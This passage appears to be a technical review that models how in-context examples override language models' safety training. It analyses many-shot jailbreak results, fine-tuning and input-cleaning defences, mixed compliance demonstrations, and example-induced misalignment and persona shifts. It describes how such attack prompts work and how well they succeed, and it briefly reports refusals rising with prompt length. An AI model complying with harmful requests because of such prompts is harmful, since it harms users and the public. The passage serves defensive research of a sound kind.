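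Film reviews with reversed labels show how this differs from a kernel. Let tone be +1 for glowing and −1 for harsh, and let the label be +1 for POS and −1 for NEG. A glowing review labelled NEG adds (−1)(+1) = −1 to the sum, and a harsh review labelled POS adds (+1)(−1) = −1. Both make Δ*W* negative, so a new glowing review gets NEG. Linear attention thus learns the reversed rule from either kind of review, whereas a kernel over labels treats the harsh one as evidence for POS.

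Softmax attention doesn't reduce to such an update. It divides its weights by a total that changes with every query, and no table of fixed size can reproduce how the exponential combines each key with the query for all queries. For small scores, exp(*z*) is close to 1 + *z*, which restores the linear form plus an offset. This approximation is good at *z* = 0.1 (1.105 against 1.1) but poor at *z* = 3 (20.1 against 4), so it fails when attention concentrates on a few similar examples, the case that matters most to the kernel view. Dai and colleagues drop the softmax to simplify their analysis. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, a single softmax head couldn't match a gradient step, though a second head could approximately subtract the offset.

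### Parametric and nonparametric attention

McDermott, Heath and Parhi (2026), in *Position*, call linear attention parametric because it condenses any number of examples into a table of fixed size. Softmax attention is nonparametric because it keeps every key and value and compares them with each new query.

The fixed size limits how accurate the fit can be. Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Local Linear Attention* that if the true relation between keys and values isn't linear, the error of a single linear fit never falls to zero, however many examples there are, whereas the error of a local average does. But local averages are inaccurate at the edge of the data, where all the neighbours lie on one side. Their proposed method fits a separate line around each query, and they reduce the memory this needs. The edge matters for override because a request unlike any of the examples would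 fall there. A local average would then repeat the nearest labels, while a linear fit would extend the rule.

Most current language models use softmax attention at least in part, so they don't have to condense the examples. They could still build a task vector in a middle layer and also attend to individual examples in later layers.

### Whether language models perform gradient descent

Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same examples, using models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. In-context learning corrected 86% of the mistakes that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one. But it was much more accurate than fine-tuning overall (92.7% against 73.9% on one set of film reviews with the smaller model), so it would have corrected many of the same mistakes whatever its mechanism. The two methods also changed the attention outputs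 in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score about 0.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found that part of this similarity comes from how the measure rescales the vectors. They removed the rescaling and used models with random weights, which cannot learn in context, as a control. Across five datasets, the similarity averaged 0.086 for the trained model and 0.088 for the untrained one. On a measure of changes in attention scores, the trained model scored higher, at 0.22 against 0.15.

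They also point out that a gradient step changes each layer using information from later layers, whereas in-context learning at one layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. A version of gradient descent that trains each layer separately was more similar to in-context learning, but the average similarity was still only 0.167. A weaker form of the hypothesis might therefore still hold.

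Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the supporting theory concerns models trained specifically on prompts of examples, or weights that researchers set by hand. In LLaMA-7B, the hand-set construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. Standard gradient descent on a batch gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, but language models are sensitive to order. The same objection applies to a kernel that ignores position. In their experiments on LLaMA-7B, fine-tuning and in-context learning favoured different tokens. They couldn't test every subset of weights that might contain a hidden learner, and they leave the general question open.

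### A task vector as an average

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts as a single artificial example, a weighted sum of the real ones. In their theory, the weights don't depend on the request, so a task vector is close to a kernel average with unlimited bandwidth, except that it averages internal states instead of labels. This difference matters because earlier layers can merge each input with its answer, producing states that each represent "reversed". Averaging these states preserves that information even when the examples have equal numbers of POS and NEG labels, which would cancel out if the labels themselves were averaged.

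One artificial example can't express every rule. Dong and colleagues mixed pairs of opposite tasks, so that "a" becomes "A" but "B" becomes "b". With ten examples in the prompt, Llama-7B got every answer right, but with a task vector it got only 55%, usually finding the right letter but not the right case. The full prompt must provide something the single vector lacks, perhaps a comparison between the request and similar examples, as in the kernel view, or several vectors at once.

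Under this theory, a linear rule built from one example can only push the answer in one direction or its opposite, which is enough to reverse two labels but not to rotate three. This would fit the slower override that Bigelow and colleagues found with rotated financial labels, though a low prior on such an odd task would also explain it.

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, show exactly what examples do to a softmax head:

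*u* = *w* *u*′ + *b*

Here *u*′ is the head's output when it ignores the examples, *w* is the share of attention on the text outside the examples, and *b* is the sum of the examples' values, each multiplied by its attention weight. If *n* examples have equal scores, *w* is *c*/(*n* + *c*), as in the start-token model, except that *c* now covers all the text outside the examples. Examples therefore reduce the contribution of *u*′ as well as adding *b*, whereas a fixed vector can only add to the output.

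The researchers measured *w* and *b* throughout four models using eight examples, averaged them over many requests, and applied the averages to new requests without examples. This recovered much of the benefit of the examples and worked better overall than fixed vectors, which fail on complex tasks. Both quantities were also highly consistent across requests for the same task. A narrow kernel would make *b* change substantially from one request to the next, so this consistency is evidence for a broad average. However, the averages didn't recover the full benefit, so similarity may still have some effect.

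### Predictions for override

If the model relies on a task vector, the similarity between an example and the request should stop mattering once the vector has formed, so κ in the override formula would be the same for every example. Film reviews with reversed labels should also make the model reverse the labels on restaurant reviews, if the vector encodes the instruction "reverse the label" and not "reverse the label for films". The table compares how examples with reversed labels would affect the answer to a glowing film review.

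| Example | Narrow kernel over labels | Linear weight update | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glowing film review, NEG | Strong push to NEG | Strong push to NEG | Push to NEG |
| Harsh film review, POS | Slight push to POS | Strong push to NEG | Push to NEG |
| Glowing restaurant review, NEG | Weak push to NEG | Depends on shared features | Push to NEG |

This account doesn't specify how broad the instruction is, so any failure to carry over could be explained after the fact by assuming a narrower one. It also doesn't specify how the effect changes with the number of examples, *n*, which depends on how attention builds the vector. If softmax attention builds it, the examples' share of the weight grows as *n*/(*n* + *c*), as in the kernel view. A plain linear-attention sum would instead grow without limit as *n* increases. Von Oswald and colleagues' version divides by *n*, so more examples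 make the update more accurate but not larger. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi object that nothing explains how a model would set this factor for each prompt.

Function vectors work in text unlike the prompts they were extracted from, but Todd and colleagues extracted and inserted them by hand. To override trained behaviour, the examples must also produce a strong enough vector on their own, while the model is processing a request it was trained to answer differently.

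## How override grows with the number of examples

Both the kernel and Bayesian accounts allow in-context examples to override trained behaviour. The kernel account predicts that override increases gradually from the first example, while Bayesian updating between two fixed rules predicts a sudden switch. The most extensive measurements come from *Many Shot Jailbreaking*, a 2024 study of models that their developers have since replaced.

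### The power law

Anil and colleagues showed models a series of examples in which an assistant acts against its training, followed by a new request. They sampled answers and classified them, and they also measured the negative log-likelihood of one particular unwanted answer. On every task, the negative log-likelihood followed

*L*(*n*) = *C* · *n*^(−α) + *K*

which is the earlier power law with *C* for its level and an added floor *K*.

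"Many-shot Jailbreaking" reports tests of Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B on yes-or-no questions about psychopathic traits. All five curves became straight once there were enough examples, and every model adopted the trait by about 128 examples. Most of the other tests used only Claude 2.0, with up to about 256 examples. Some used examples of insulting answers to innocent questions, and others used examples of compliance with requests that the model normally refuses. Some of the same researchers repeated the refusal test with separate code on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public test set. Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of them after 128 examples.

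The base model behind Claude 2.0 gave similar curves on six harmless tests, including trivia, logic puzzles and common-sense questions. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that override and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. The evidence is weak because very different systems also follow power laws. For example, *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) fits a power law to the errors of video models. In one case, each doubling of the number of examples reduces the error by 5.9%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.09. A power law can also be hard to distinguish from other laws. Arora and colleagues found that several laws fitted their curves about equally well.

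### Response rates

Claude 2.0 insulted the user in half of its answers after about 8 examples, but needed about 256 to pass 90%. This rise is slower than any of the three formulas predicts. With *c*/κ = 8, the override formula gives 50% at 8 examples, 90% at 72 and 97% at 256. Pure Bayes, starting from a probability of 0.001 and crossing one half at 8 examples, reaches 99% by the 14th example. The Bayesian version with α = 0.5 reaches 99% by the 23rd.

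These rates are averages over many questions. If the model switched abruptly on each question, after 3 examples on some and 300 on others, the average would still rise slowly. The insult data fit the kernel better than a single Bayesian curve, but they don't show that the model's answer to any one question changes gradually.

The refusal data are more detailed. The table shows how often Claude 2.0 complied with requests for help with deception, alongside four calculated curves. Every published rate is a multiple of 1/256, so each was probably measured on 256 requests. All four curves start at 0.39%, the measured rate with one example. The override formula uses *c*/κ = 125, and both Bayesian curves cross 50% at 125 examples. The log-odds curve uses the earlier formula, in which examples can add at most *s* to the log-odds, with *s* = 7 and *c*/κ = 25.

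| Examples | Measured | Override formula | Log-odds version | Pure Bayes | Bayes, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 1.2% | 6.4% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 16 | 5.9% | 11.7% | 5.7% | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 18.4% | 20.7% | 16.6% | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| 64 | 36.7% | 34.1% | 37.6% | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| 128 | 51.2% | 50.8% | 57.8% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| 205 | 72.7% | 62.3% | 66.8% | 97.2% | 82.6% |

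Pure Bayes predicts far too abrupt a rise in override. The override formula fits well between 32 and 128 examples but rises too early. At 8 examples it predicts about 16 compliant answers out of 256, while Claude 2.0 gave 3. The other three categories of request show the same delay. For example, compliance with requests involving discrimination rose from 2% at 16 examples to 33% at 64 and 64% at 128.

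In the override formula, doubling the number of examples raises the log-odds by at most ln 2, or 0.69. Averaging over requests with different values of *c* can only make the rise gentler. On the deception requests, the log-odds rose by 1.02 per doubling between 16 and 205 examples. So the formula cannot fit these data if *c* and κ stay fixed as examples are added, whatever their values for each request. A prior weight that shrinks as examples accumulate, as Ma and colleagues' results suggested, could produce the steeper rise.

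The log-odds version fits best, but it has one more adjustable parameter than the override formula, and its parameter values were chosen to match the data. It also implies that compliance would level off at 81%. Anil and colleagues saw no plateau in prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens, but compliance was still below 81% at the longest prompts in the table.

Pure Bayes could also produce a gradual curve if individual requests switch sharply at different numbers of examples and the curve averages over them. Distinguishing this from the log-odds version would require the probability of compliance for each request at each number of examples.

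### What the exponents measure

The override formula predicts an exponent of 1 for long prompts. Noise from varied examples could lower the exponent to 1/2 for a single prompt, but not for an average over many prompts, as the conference version of *Many Shot Jailbreaking* confirms.

On long answers, the measured lines are much flatter than either rate. For the refused requests, the plotted negative log-likelihoods lie roughly between 400 and 560 as the number of examples goes from 1 to 64. Even a curve that fell from 560 to 400 would have an exponent of only about 0.08. The insult curves are similarly flat.

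A high floor can make a curve's approach to it look slower than it is. For example, *L* = 100 + 20/*n* approaches its floor with an exponent of 1, but its average slope on logarithmic axes is only about −0.05 over the first 32 examples. The curve is visibly bent, however, because it falls from 120 to 102.5 over the first eight examples and then by less than 2 over the next 24. The published lines keep falling steadily, so a floor alone is an unlikely explanation.

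The length of the answers matters more. Anil and colleagues add up the negative log-likelihoods of all the tokens in an answer. For an answer that shows the behaviour, this total has two parts:

−log *P*(answer) = −log *P*(behaviour) − log *P*(wording, given the behaviour)

After 8 examples, Claude 2.0 insulted the user about half the time. If the chance was similar for every question, the behaviour contributes 0.69 to the total. The insult totals are above 100, so the wording of the insults accounts for more than 99% of each total.

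Models also learn wording from examples. One model wrote all the insults in response to the same instruction, so they share a vocabulary and a tone. Claude 2.0 could therefore get better at predicting the next insult as it saw more of them, even if it became no more likely to insult anyone. This means we can't use the shallow exponents on long answers to test the override formula's exponent of 1, which concerns the choice of behaviour.

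Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem because their answers are short. For Claude 2.0 on five personality questionnaires, the plotted values fall from roughly 10 to roughly 0.001 as examples accumulate, and the model eventually gives the matching answer close to 100% of the time. The override formula can't produce such a large change so quickly. In the formula, a negative log-likelihood of 5 after one example requires *c*/κ = 147, which gives a probability of only 47% at 128 examples and 64% at 256. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the formula's curve is never steeper than −1, and averaging over questions doesn't change that limit.

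These questions therefore favour a faster, more Bayesian switch, as in Bigelow and colleagues' fits to similar questionnaires. A purely Bayesian model doesn't match the reported shape either, because its curve should keep getting steeper on logarithmic axes instead of becoming a straight line.

### Intercept and slope under training

Anil and colleagues then measured the curves at several stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on ordinary dialogues both raised the intercept, which means that the unwanted answers became less likely. Neither reduced the slope. (One figure caption says that training decreased the intercept, but the main text and the plots show an increase.)

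The intercept increased greatly during reinforcement learning, and a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities explains only a small part of the increase. Reinforcement learning can make these probabilities more extreme, as lowering the temperature would. Temperature is the setting that controls how evenly the model spreads probability over possible words. Raising it again lowered the intercept somewhat, with the best result at 1.3.

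They also trained models specifically to resist these prompts. In the supervised version, the model saw up to ten examples of harmful or harmless answers and was always trained to give a harmless answer next. This training used up to about a billion tokens. In the reinforcement version, a smaller Claude 2.0 model generated its own answers to such prompts, and a preference model penalised the harmful ones. In tests with up to 30 examples, both methods raised the intercept but left the slope largely unchanged, and the floor *K* didn't shift significantly.

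A higher intercept can still be a substantial defence. If the exponent is 0.08, raising *C* by 10% multiplies the number of examples needed to reach the same negative log-likelihood by about 3.3. With an exponent of 1, only 10% more examples would be needed. But as long as the slope stays the same, a long enough prompt can always offset the higher intercept, and Anil and colleagues conclude that none of these methods gives lasting protection.

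The second kernel prediction, that training changes the intercept but not the slope, applies only to long prompts, so this result supports it less than it appears to. Between 1 and 30 examples, raising *c* from 8 to 80 would change the formula's average slope from −0.66 to −0.36, so tests of this length should have shown a clear flattening if training had made the prior ten times heavier.

The size of the increase is also hard to explain by a change in *c*. While the new behaviour is still unlikely, multiplying *c* by ten adds at most ln 10, or 2.3, to the negative log-likelihood. The insult curves during reinforcement learning range from about 100 to 160. To add 30 this way, training would have to multiply *c* by about ten trillion. Most of the increase more likely comes from a change in the model's wording.

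Two results on harmless answers support this explanation. After enough targeted supervised training, examples of harmless answers no longer made further harmless answers more likely. Anil and colleagues explain that the model had already learned the distribution of those answers, so the examples gave it no new information. Targeted reinforcement learning made the harmless test answers less likely, which they attribute to a growing difference between the model's style and that of the test answers.

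The same change in style could raise the intercept for harmful answers. The constant slope could mean that the model learns the wording of harmful answers from the examples as quickly as before, even if the chance of override changes. Anil and colleagues report only likelihoods for these training runs, so it is unclear how much the rate of harmful answers changed.

### Model size

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper slopes on the insult data, so they more quickly adopted the behaviour shown in the examples. Anil and colleagues warn that override may therefore become easier as models grow.

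Another part of the same paper gives a different result. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they fitted an older family of models with up to 52 billion weights. Their formula uses both the number of examples *n* and the number of weights *N*:

*L*(*n*, *N*) = *C*ₙ(1 + *n*/*n*꜀)^(−αₙ) + *C*_N(1 + *N*/*N*꜀)^(−α_N)

In the formula, model size changes only the floor, and the part that depends on examples is the same for every size. With six adjustable parameters, the formula fits both datasets well, but it fails on the psychopathy questions.

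The two results may be partly compatible, because a lower floor can make a slope look steeper. Suppose two models each have a negative log-likelihood of 10/√*n* plus a floor, which is 50 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger. Both learn from examples at the same rate, but on log-log axes a straight line through the first and 64th examples has a slope of −0.04 for the smaller model and −0.14 for the larger.

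Size could affect *c* or κ in the override formula, but neither changes the formula's final slope. A change in slope with size would therefore be evidence against the formula, unless the floor only made the slope appear to change.

### Fine-tuning that flattened the slope

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) found the same power law in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using up to 48 examples. Unlike in the 2024 study, which Panickssery also worked on, training changed the slope.

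The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 prompts. Some contained long series of unwanted answers followed by an appropriate one, and others contained ordinary conversations or number sequences to preserve the model's general abilities. They also tested input cleaning, in which the company running the model strips the user's text of the special markers that separate speakers in a conversation.

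On the insult data, fine-tuning changed the slope from −0.013 to 0.001 for each doubling of the number of examples. Their measure is the average negative log-likelihood per token, so it still depends heavily on wording, but they also sampled answers and had two other language models judge them. The table shows what share of the answers to the insult prompts the judges found inappropriate, with a range where the judges differed.

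| Model | No examples | 4 examples | 48 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 42% | 96–97% |
| Fine-tuned | 2–3% | 2% | 0–3% |

For the original model, the first two rates give *c*/κ = 5.8, and the override formula then predicts 89% at 48 examples. Pure Bayes fitted to the same two rates predicts almost exactly 100%. The measured rate lies between these two predictions, but three points are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

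The fine-tuned model barely responded to the examples. Even if 3% is the true rate at 48 examples, the override formula fits only if *c*/κ is in the thousands. With such a heavy prior, the formula also predicts an almost flat curve at this length, so the flattening could be consistent with the second kernel prediction. Only much longer prompts could show whether the curve eventually steepens again, but Ackerman and Panickssery kept theirs within 8,192 tokens.

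On one set of harmful requests, Ackerman and Panickssery judged that override begins when the negative log-likelihood per token falls to about 1. They estimated by extrapolation that the fine-tuned model would reach this level at about 256 examples, but their rounded slope and intercept give about 550. The fitted line is so flat that small errors in the fit greatly change the predicted number of examples.

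The kernel view has more trouble explaining the result for another set of harmful requests, where the fine-tuned model's slope was positive, at 0.010 ± 0.001. Each additional example of an unwanted answer made another such answer slightly less likely. An average with positive weights can't behave this way, because every example of a behaviour pulls the estimate towards that behaviour. The model may have learned to refuse after a long series of such answers. The Bayesian account can accommodate that as one more task in the model's prior, but would not have predicted it.

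Fine-tuning flattened the slope here but not in 2024. Ackerman and Panickssery credit the training prompts that simulated cleaned input, saying that without them the model didn't generalise beyond its training set. Prompt length could also have contributed. Their training prompts had between 8 and 65 examples, which covers most of the range they tested. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with at most ten examples and tested on up to 30, so their models had to generalise to longer prompts.

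Input cleaning alone cut inappropriate answers at the longest prompts to 1% or less on three sets of harmful requests, but only to 54–73% on the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that a model this small has trouble following a conversation without its usual markers, so some of this benefit may disappear in larger models.

Fine-tuning had modest side effects. The model still learned a new task from examples as well as before, and it refused fewer harmless requests. But in long ordinary conversations, the judges preferred the original model's answer 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18–22% of the time, mostly because of style.

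### Current models

There seems to be no published curve of this kind for the leading models of late 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in its April 2024 summary of *Many Shot Jailbreaking* that it had put mitigations in place, so the 2024 rates may have quickly become outdated even for the models tested.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, cover related tests. In one 2026 card, Anthropic lists results for single harmful requests and multi-turn conversations, but has no separate heading for many-shot prompts. The multi-turn tests cannot replace a many-shot test, because in them the model normally writes its own earlier answers and can refuse at every turn.

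Safeguards outside the model complicate the comparison further. Anthropic runs Claude Fable 5.1 with classifiers that block some requests related to hacking, so a refusal from the full system doesn't show the relative influence of examples and training on the model itself.

Long prompts can also change refusals even with no examples of unwanted behaviour. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) measured how often models decline to answer questions based on a false premise. Claude Haiku's rate rose from 0% with 2,000 tokens of context to 89.6% with 128,000, and Sonnet 5's reached 78.8% with 512,000. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that the refusal rates of models acting as agents shifted unpredictably as padding lengthened the prompt. A new many-shot study would therefore need control prompts of the same length, filled with unrelated text, to separate the effect of the examples from that of length.

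## Whether examples count more when they resemble the request

The kernel account differs most from the Bayesian and task-vector accounts in giving much more importance to an example's similarity to the request. If a model averages examples weighted by that similarity, one close example should influence the output as much as many distant ones.

### Similar examples on ordinary tasks

Prompt designers often choose examples that resemble the request. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) lists similarity among the established criteria, along with diversity and order. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, measured how much this helps as prompts grow. One of their tasks, Banking-77, sorts bank customers' messages into 77 categories. They compared randomly drawn examples with examples retrieved by BM25, a standard search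 method, for sharing the most distinctive words with the request. Retrieval raised accuracy by 51.5 percentage points with one example, but only 4.9 points with 1,500.

A kernel would produce this narrowing of the gap between retrieved and random examples. A single random example has about a 1 in 77 chance of being in the right category, while a retrieved one is much more likely to be. But 1,500 random examples include about 19 per category, so the prompt already contains close neighbours that attention can pick out. However, a model that had learned the general task from 1,500 examples wouldn't need retrieval either.

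To separate these explanations, Bertsch and colleagues let the request attend to every example, but let each example attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt. With blocks of 50 examples, a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model kept 95% of its full-attention accuracy on Banking-77. Adding more blocks of the same size improved accuracy. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that long prompts help mainly because the request can attend to more relevant examples, not because the model works out better boundaries between the categories.

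The test is not conclusive. With blocks of 50, an example can still attend to as many as 199 others, and with blocks of fewer than ten, accuracy fell almost to zero. So examples need some context from each other to be useful, which a plain average of separate input–answer pairs doesn't explain. A task vector could also pass the test if the model formed it at the request's position by averaging all the examples equally.

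Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, tested similarity more directly, and on more than classification. They used BM25 to rank the examples by similarity to each request, then removed either the most or the least similar 10%. On classification tasks, removing the most similar examples hurt performance much more. On mathematics, summarisation and most reasoning tasks, it hardly mattered which examples they removed. The pattern held when they replaced the similar examples with dissimilar ones that had the same labels, so missing labels can't explain it.

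On Banking-77 and a similar task, two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters did almost as well with only the closest 10% of examples as with all of them. To see what this would mean for override, suppose that the closest 100 of 1,000 examples have a similarity κ of 1 and the other 900 have 0.01. The closest 100 then carry 100 of the 109 units of weight. If the trained behaviour has a prior weight *c* of 50 and the new behaviour starts with a probability near zero, the full prompt would raise the new behaviour's probability to 69%, but without the closest 100 examples it would reach only 15%. Zou and colleagues didn't test conflicts with trained behaviour, so this is only a prediction.

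Their results on the other tasks are harder to interpret. The model may weight all the examples equally, or it may make little use of any of them. For some of these tasks, repeating a few examples worked about as well as adding new ones.

Examples can also differ in value for reasons unrelated to the request. *From Few to Many* (2025) ranks examples by an importance score and finds that a few of the best can match or beat the full set on three reasoning tasks. Attention allows an example to be useful across requests, because its key can score highly with many queries. An experiment on similarity therefore has to test the same examples on several requests, or we may credit similarity for an effect of general usefulness.

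### Mixed examples of compliance

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, studied similarity where it conflicts with safety training. Their prompts mixed two kinds of example. In one, an assistant helps with a harmless request, and in the other it helps with a harmful one. Both show compliance, but only the second kind resembles the harmful request at the end of the prompt. They compared three hypotheses:

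- Total count: only the total number of examples matters, because the model learns a general rule to comply.
- Harmful count: only the harmful examples matter, because the model already helps with harmless requests and learns nothing from seeing it done.
- Joint count: both kinds matter, and the harmless examples either raise compliance with harmful requests (amplification) or lower it (dilution).

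They tested four open models on 1,404 harmful requests from three public test sets, with two random draws of examples for each request. A classifier identified refusals, and every other answer counted as compliance, possibly including vague or confused ones.

The test of the total-count hypothesis kept the number of examples fixed at each of six sizes, from 4 to 128, and varied the harmful share from none to all. For Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance depended on the harmful share at every size and generally rose with it. GPT-OSS barely responded to the examples. Its small differences in compliance were statistically significant at some sizes when the harmless examples came from general conversation, but at none when they were harmless rewrites of the harmful requests. The evidence against pure counting is therefore strong for the first three models and weak for GPT-OSS.

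To separate the other two hypotheses, Dai and Patel kept the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and varied the number of harmless ones. They fitted

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ ln(*H* + 1) + β₂ ln(*B* + 1)

where *H* and *B* are the numbers of harmful and harmless (benign) examples. If β₂ is zero, the harmless examples have no effect. The last column of the table uses the fitted β₂ to calculate what 31 harmless examples would do to the odds of compliance.

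| Model | Compliance with no examples | β₂ | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.18 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.03 | 1.12 |

The harmless examples diluted the effect of the harmful ones in Llama and Gemma, roughly halving the odds of compliance. OLMo's results fit the harmful-count hypothesis. In GPT-OSS, the harmless examples slightly amplified the effect, but the fit used about 42,000 answers, enough to make even a very small effect statistically significant.

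In these prompts the harmless examples came first, so adding more of them left the harmful ones directly before the request. The dilution therefore doesn't come from moving the harmful examples further from the request. But longer prompts might change refusals by themselves, and the experiment had no control with unrelated padding.

### Why dilution contradicts a simple kernel

Suppose that a kernel counts every example as a vote to comply or to refuse. Both kinds of example show compliance, so both vote to comply. With similarity weights κ₁ for harmful examples and κ₂ for harmless ones, the override formula becomes

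*p* = ( *c* *p*₀ + κ₁*H* + κ₂*B* ) / ( *c* + κ₁*H* + κ₂*B* )

The total-count hypothesis is the case where κ₂ equals κ₁, and the harmful-count hypothesis is the case where κ₂ is zero. Values between zero and κ₁ give amplification. Dilution is impossible because each harmless example adds the same amount to the numerator and denominator of a fraction below 1, which can only raise it.

One of Llama's results is especially hard to explain with this kernel. When the prompt contained 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples in random order, all showing compliance, Llama complied with 15.8% of the harmful requests, less than half its rate with no examples.

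One way to revise the kernel account is to change what the harmless examples count towards. The next table compares four possibilities, using Llama's baseline of 0.34, κ = 1 for all examples and an illustrative *c* of 20.

| Harmless examples count as | *p* with 16 harmful examples | *p* with 48 harmless ones added |
|---|---|---|
| Votes to comply | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Nothing (κ₂ = 0) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
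| Votes for the trained behaviour | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Votes to refuse | 0.63 | 0.27 |

The third row follows naturally from attention. The weights must add up to 1, so harmless examples can take weight from the harmful ones without pushing the answer either way. This explains dilution, but it can't bring compliance below the baseline of 0.34. Only the last row falls below it, and that requires an example of helpfulness to count towards refusal.

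Even then, the estimate can't fall to 15.8% if similar examples count more. With equal weights, 16 votes to comply and 48 to refuse give at least 25%, however small *c* is. To reach 15.8%, each harmless example would need at least 1.8 times the weight of a harmful one, even though the request is harmful. The log-odds version of the kernel can reach 15.8% because it lets an example's value be as negative as necessary, but it doesn't explain why a helpful answer would have a negative value.

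Dai and Patel suggest that the harmless examples reinforce the persona of a helpful, harmless assistant. This fits the Bayesian account if the questions count as evidence as well as the answers. An assistant that complies with anything would also help with harmless requests, so the answers provide little evidence. But a conversation full of ordinary questions looks more like the conversations in which an ordinary assistant appears. However, the persona explanation doesn't predict which models will show dilution, and OLMo and GPT-OSS didn't show it.

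The overall trends changed little when Dai and Patel repeated the comparison with harmless questions on sensitive topics, and with the rewrites, which kept the sentence structure of the harmful requests. A kernel that compared wording or topic would have treated many of these examples as similar to the final request, and so as evidence for complying. The models instead distinguished the examples by whether the request was actually harmful. If they use a kernel, it must compare inputs by something like harmfulness.

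### Training stages and position

OLMo's developers also published versions from earlier in its training, so Dai and Patel could check when this distinction appeared. After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.09, so 31 harmless examples would raise the odds of compliance with a harmful request by more than a third. It fell to −0.01 after direct preference optimisation and stayed there after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

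In the override formula, this is a change in κ₂. In the earlier model, helping with a harmless request was partly relevant to a harmful one, and preference training removed that connection. The prediction that training only moves the intercept holds only if training changes *c* and not the similarity weights. Here the weights seem to have changed too, though the evidence comes from a single family of models.

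Position in the prompt also mattered. With 32 examples of each kind, changing their order shifted compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo, and the examples nearest the request had the most influence. Order had no meaningful effect in GPT-OSS. If a kernel includes position, researchers have to vary position and content separately. Otherwise, they may attribute an example's influence to its resemblance to the request when the influence comes from its position in the prompt.

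### Transfer to unrelated requests

With a narrow kernel, examples on one subject should have little effect on requests about another. In *Many Shot Jailbreaking*, the effect was weaker when the examples and the request were on different topics, but it did not always disappear.

Transfer to much less similar requests occurs in emergent misalignment, where a model learns a narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly on unrelated questions. Researchers first saw this after fine-tuning, but examples in a prompt can also cause it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave a Gemini model eight pieces of bad advice about either finance or extreme sports, then asked it 35 questions on unrelated topics such as philosophy and creative writing. When the advice appeared as examples of an assistant's answers, 28.6% of the model's answers were misaligned after the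 financial advice and 31.4% after the sports advice. When the same advice appeared as documents to consult, the rates were 1.1% and 1.4%.

If the trained probability is close to zero, the override formula gives *c*/κ = 20 for a rate of 28.6% with eight examples, so the unrelated examples carry considerable weight. To tell whether they count less than related ones, we would also need the rate on financial questions. The comparison with documents is more informative because the text of the advice was the same in both cases. A kernel that compares only content would give it the same weight, but the model apparently also used the role of the text and treated only the examples as behaviour to continue.

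Liu and colleagues found smaller gaps in a Grok model and none in several other leading and open models. Even in the Gemini model, only about 60% of the unrelated questions showed any increase.

Harmless examples can also change answers to unrelated questions. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalization* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, written as first-person questions and answers. After about six facts, the model identified as Hitler half the time. Its alignment score on five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. Elsewhere, the same post reports a score of 20–30 after 32 facts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74.

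A kernel over answers does not easily explain this result, because facts about someone's birthplace or taste in music contain no answers about ruling the world. The curve is also too steep for the override formula. If six facts are enough for 50%, the formula gives 71% at 15 facts, but Llama had reached nearly 100% by then. Berczi and colleagues fitted the curve with the formula by Bigelow and colleagues, in which the model accumulates evidence for a persona.

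Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names caused almost no shift in persona, even with up to 90 examples. These lists are about as remote from the test questions as the biographical facts are, so similarity to the request doesn't explain why the biographical facts had a larger effect. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the examples need to point to a persona the model knows well from pretraining.

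Similarity did matter in another of their experiments. They put a marker around the facts about Hitler and mixed them with an equal number of unmarked answers from an ordinary AI assistant. Llama answered as Hitler almost every time when the new question carried the marker, and stayed closer to its normal behaviour otherwise. Moving the marker to the assistant's answers reversed the pattern. A kernel produces this behaviour if the marker makes some examples much closer to the request than others. A Bayesian model can also produce it, but needs a more complicated candidate rule in which the persona depends on the marker.

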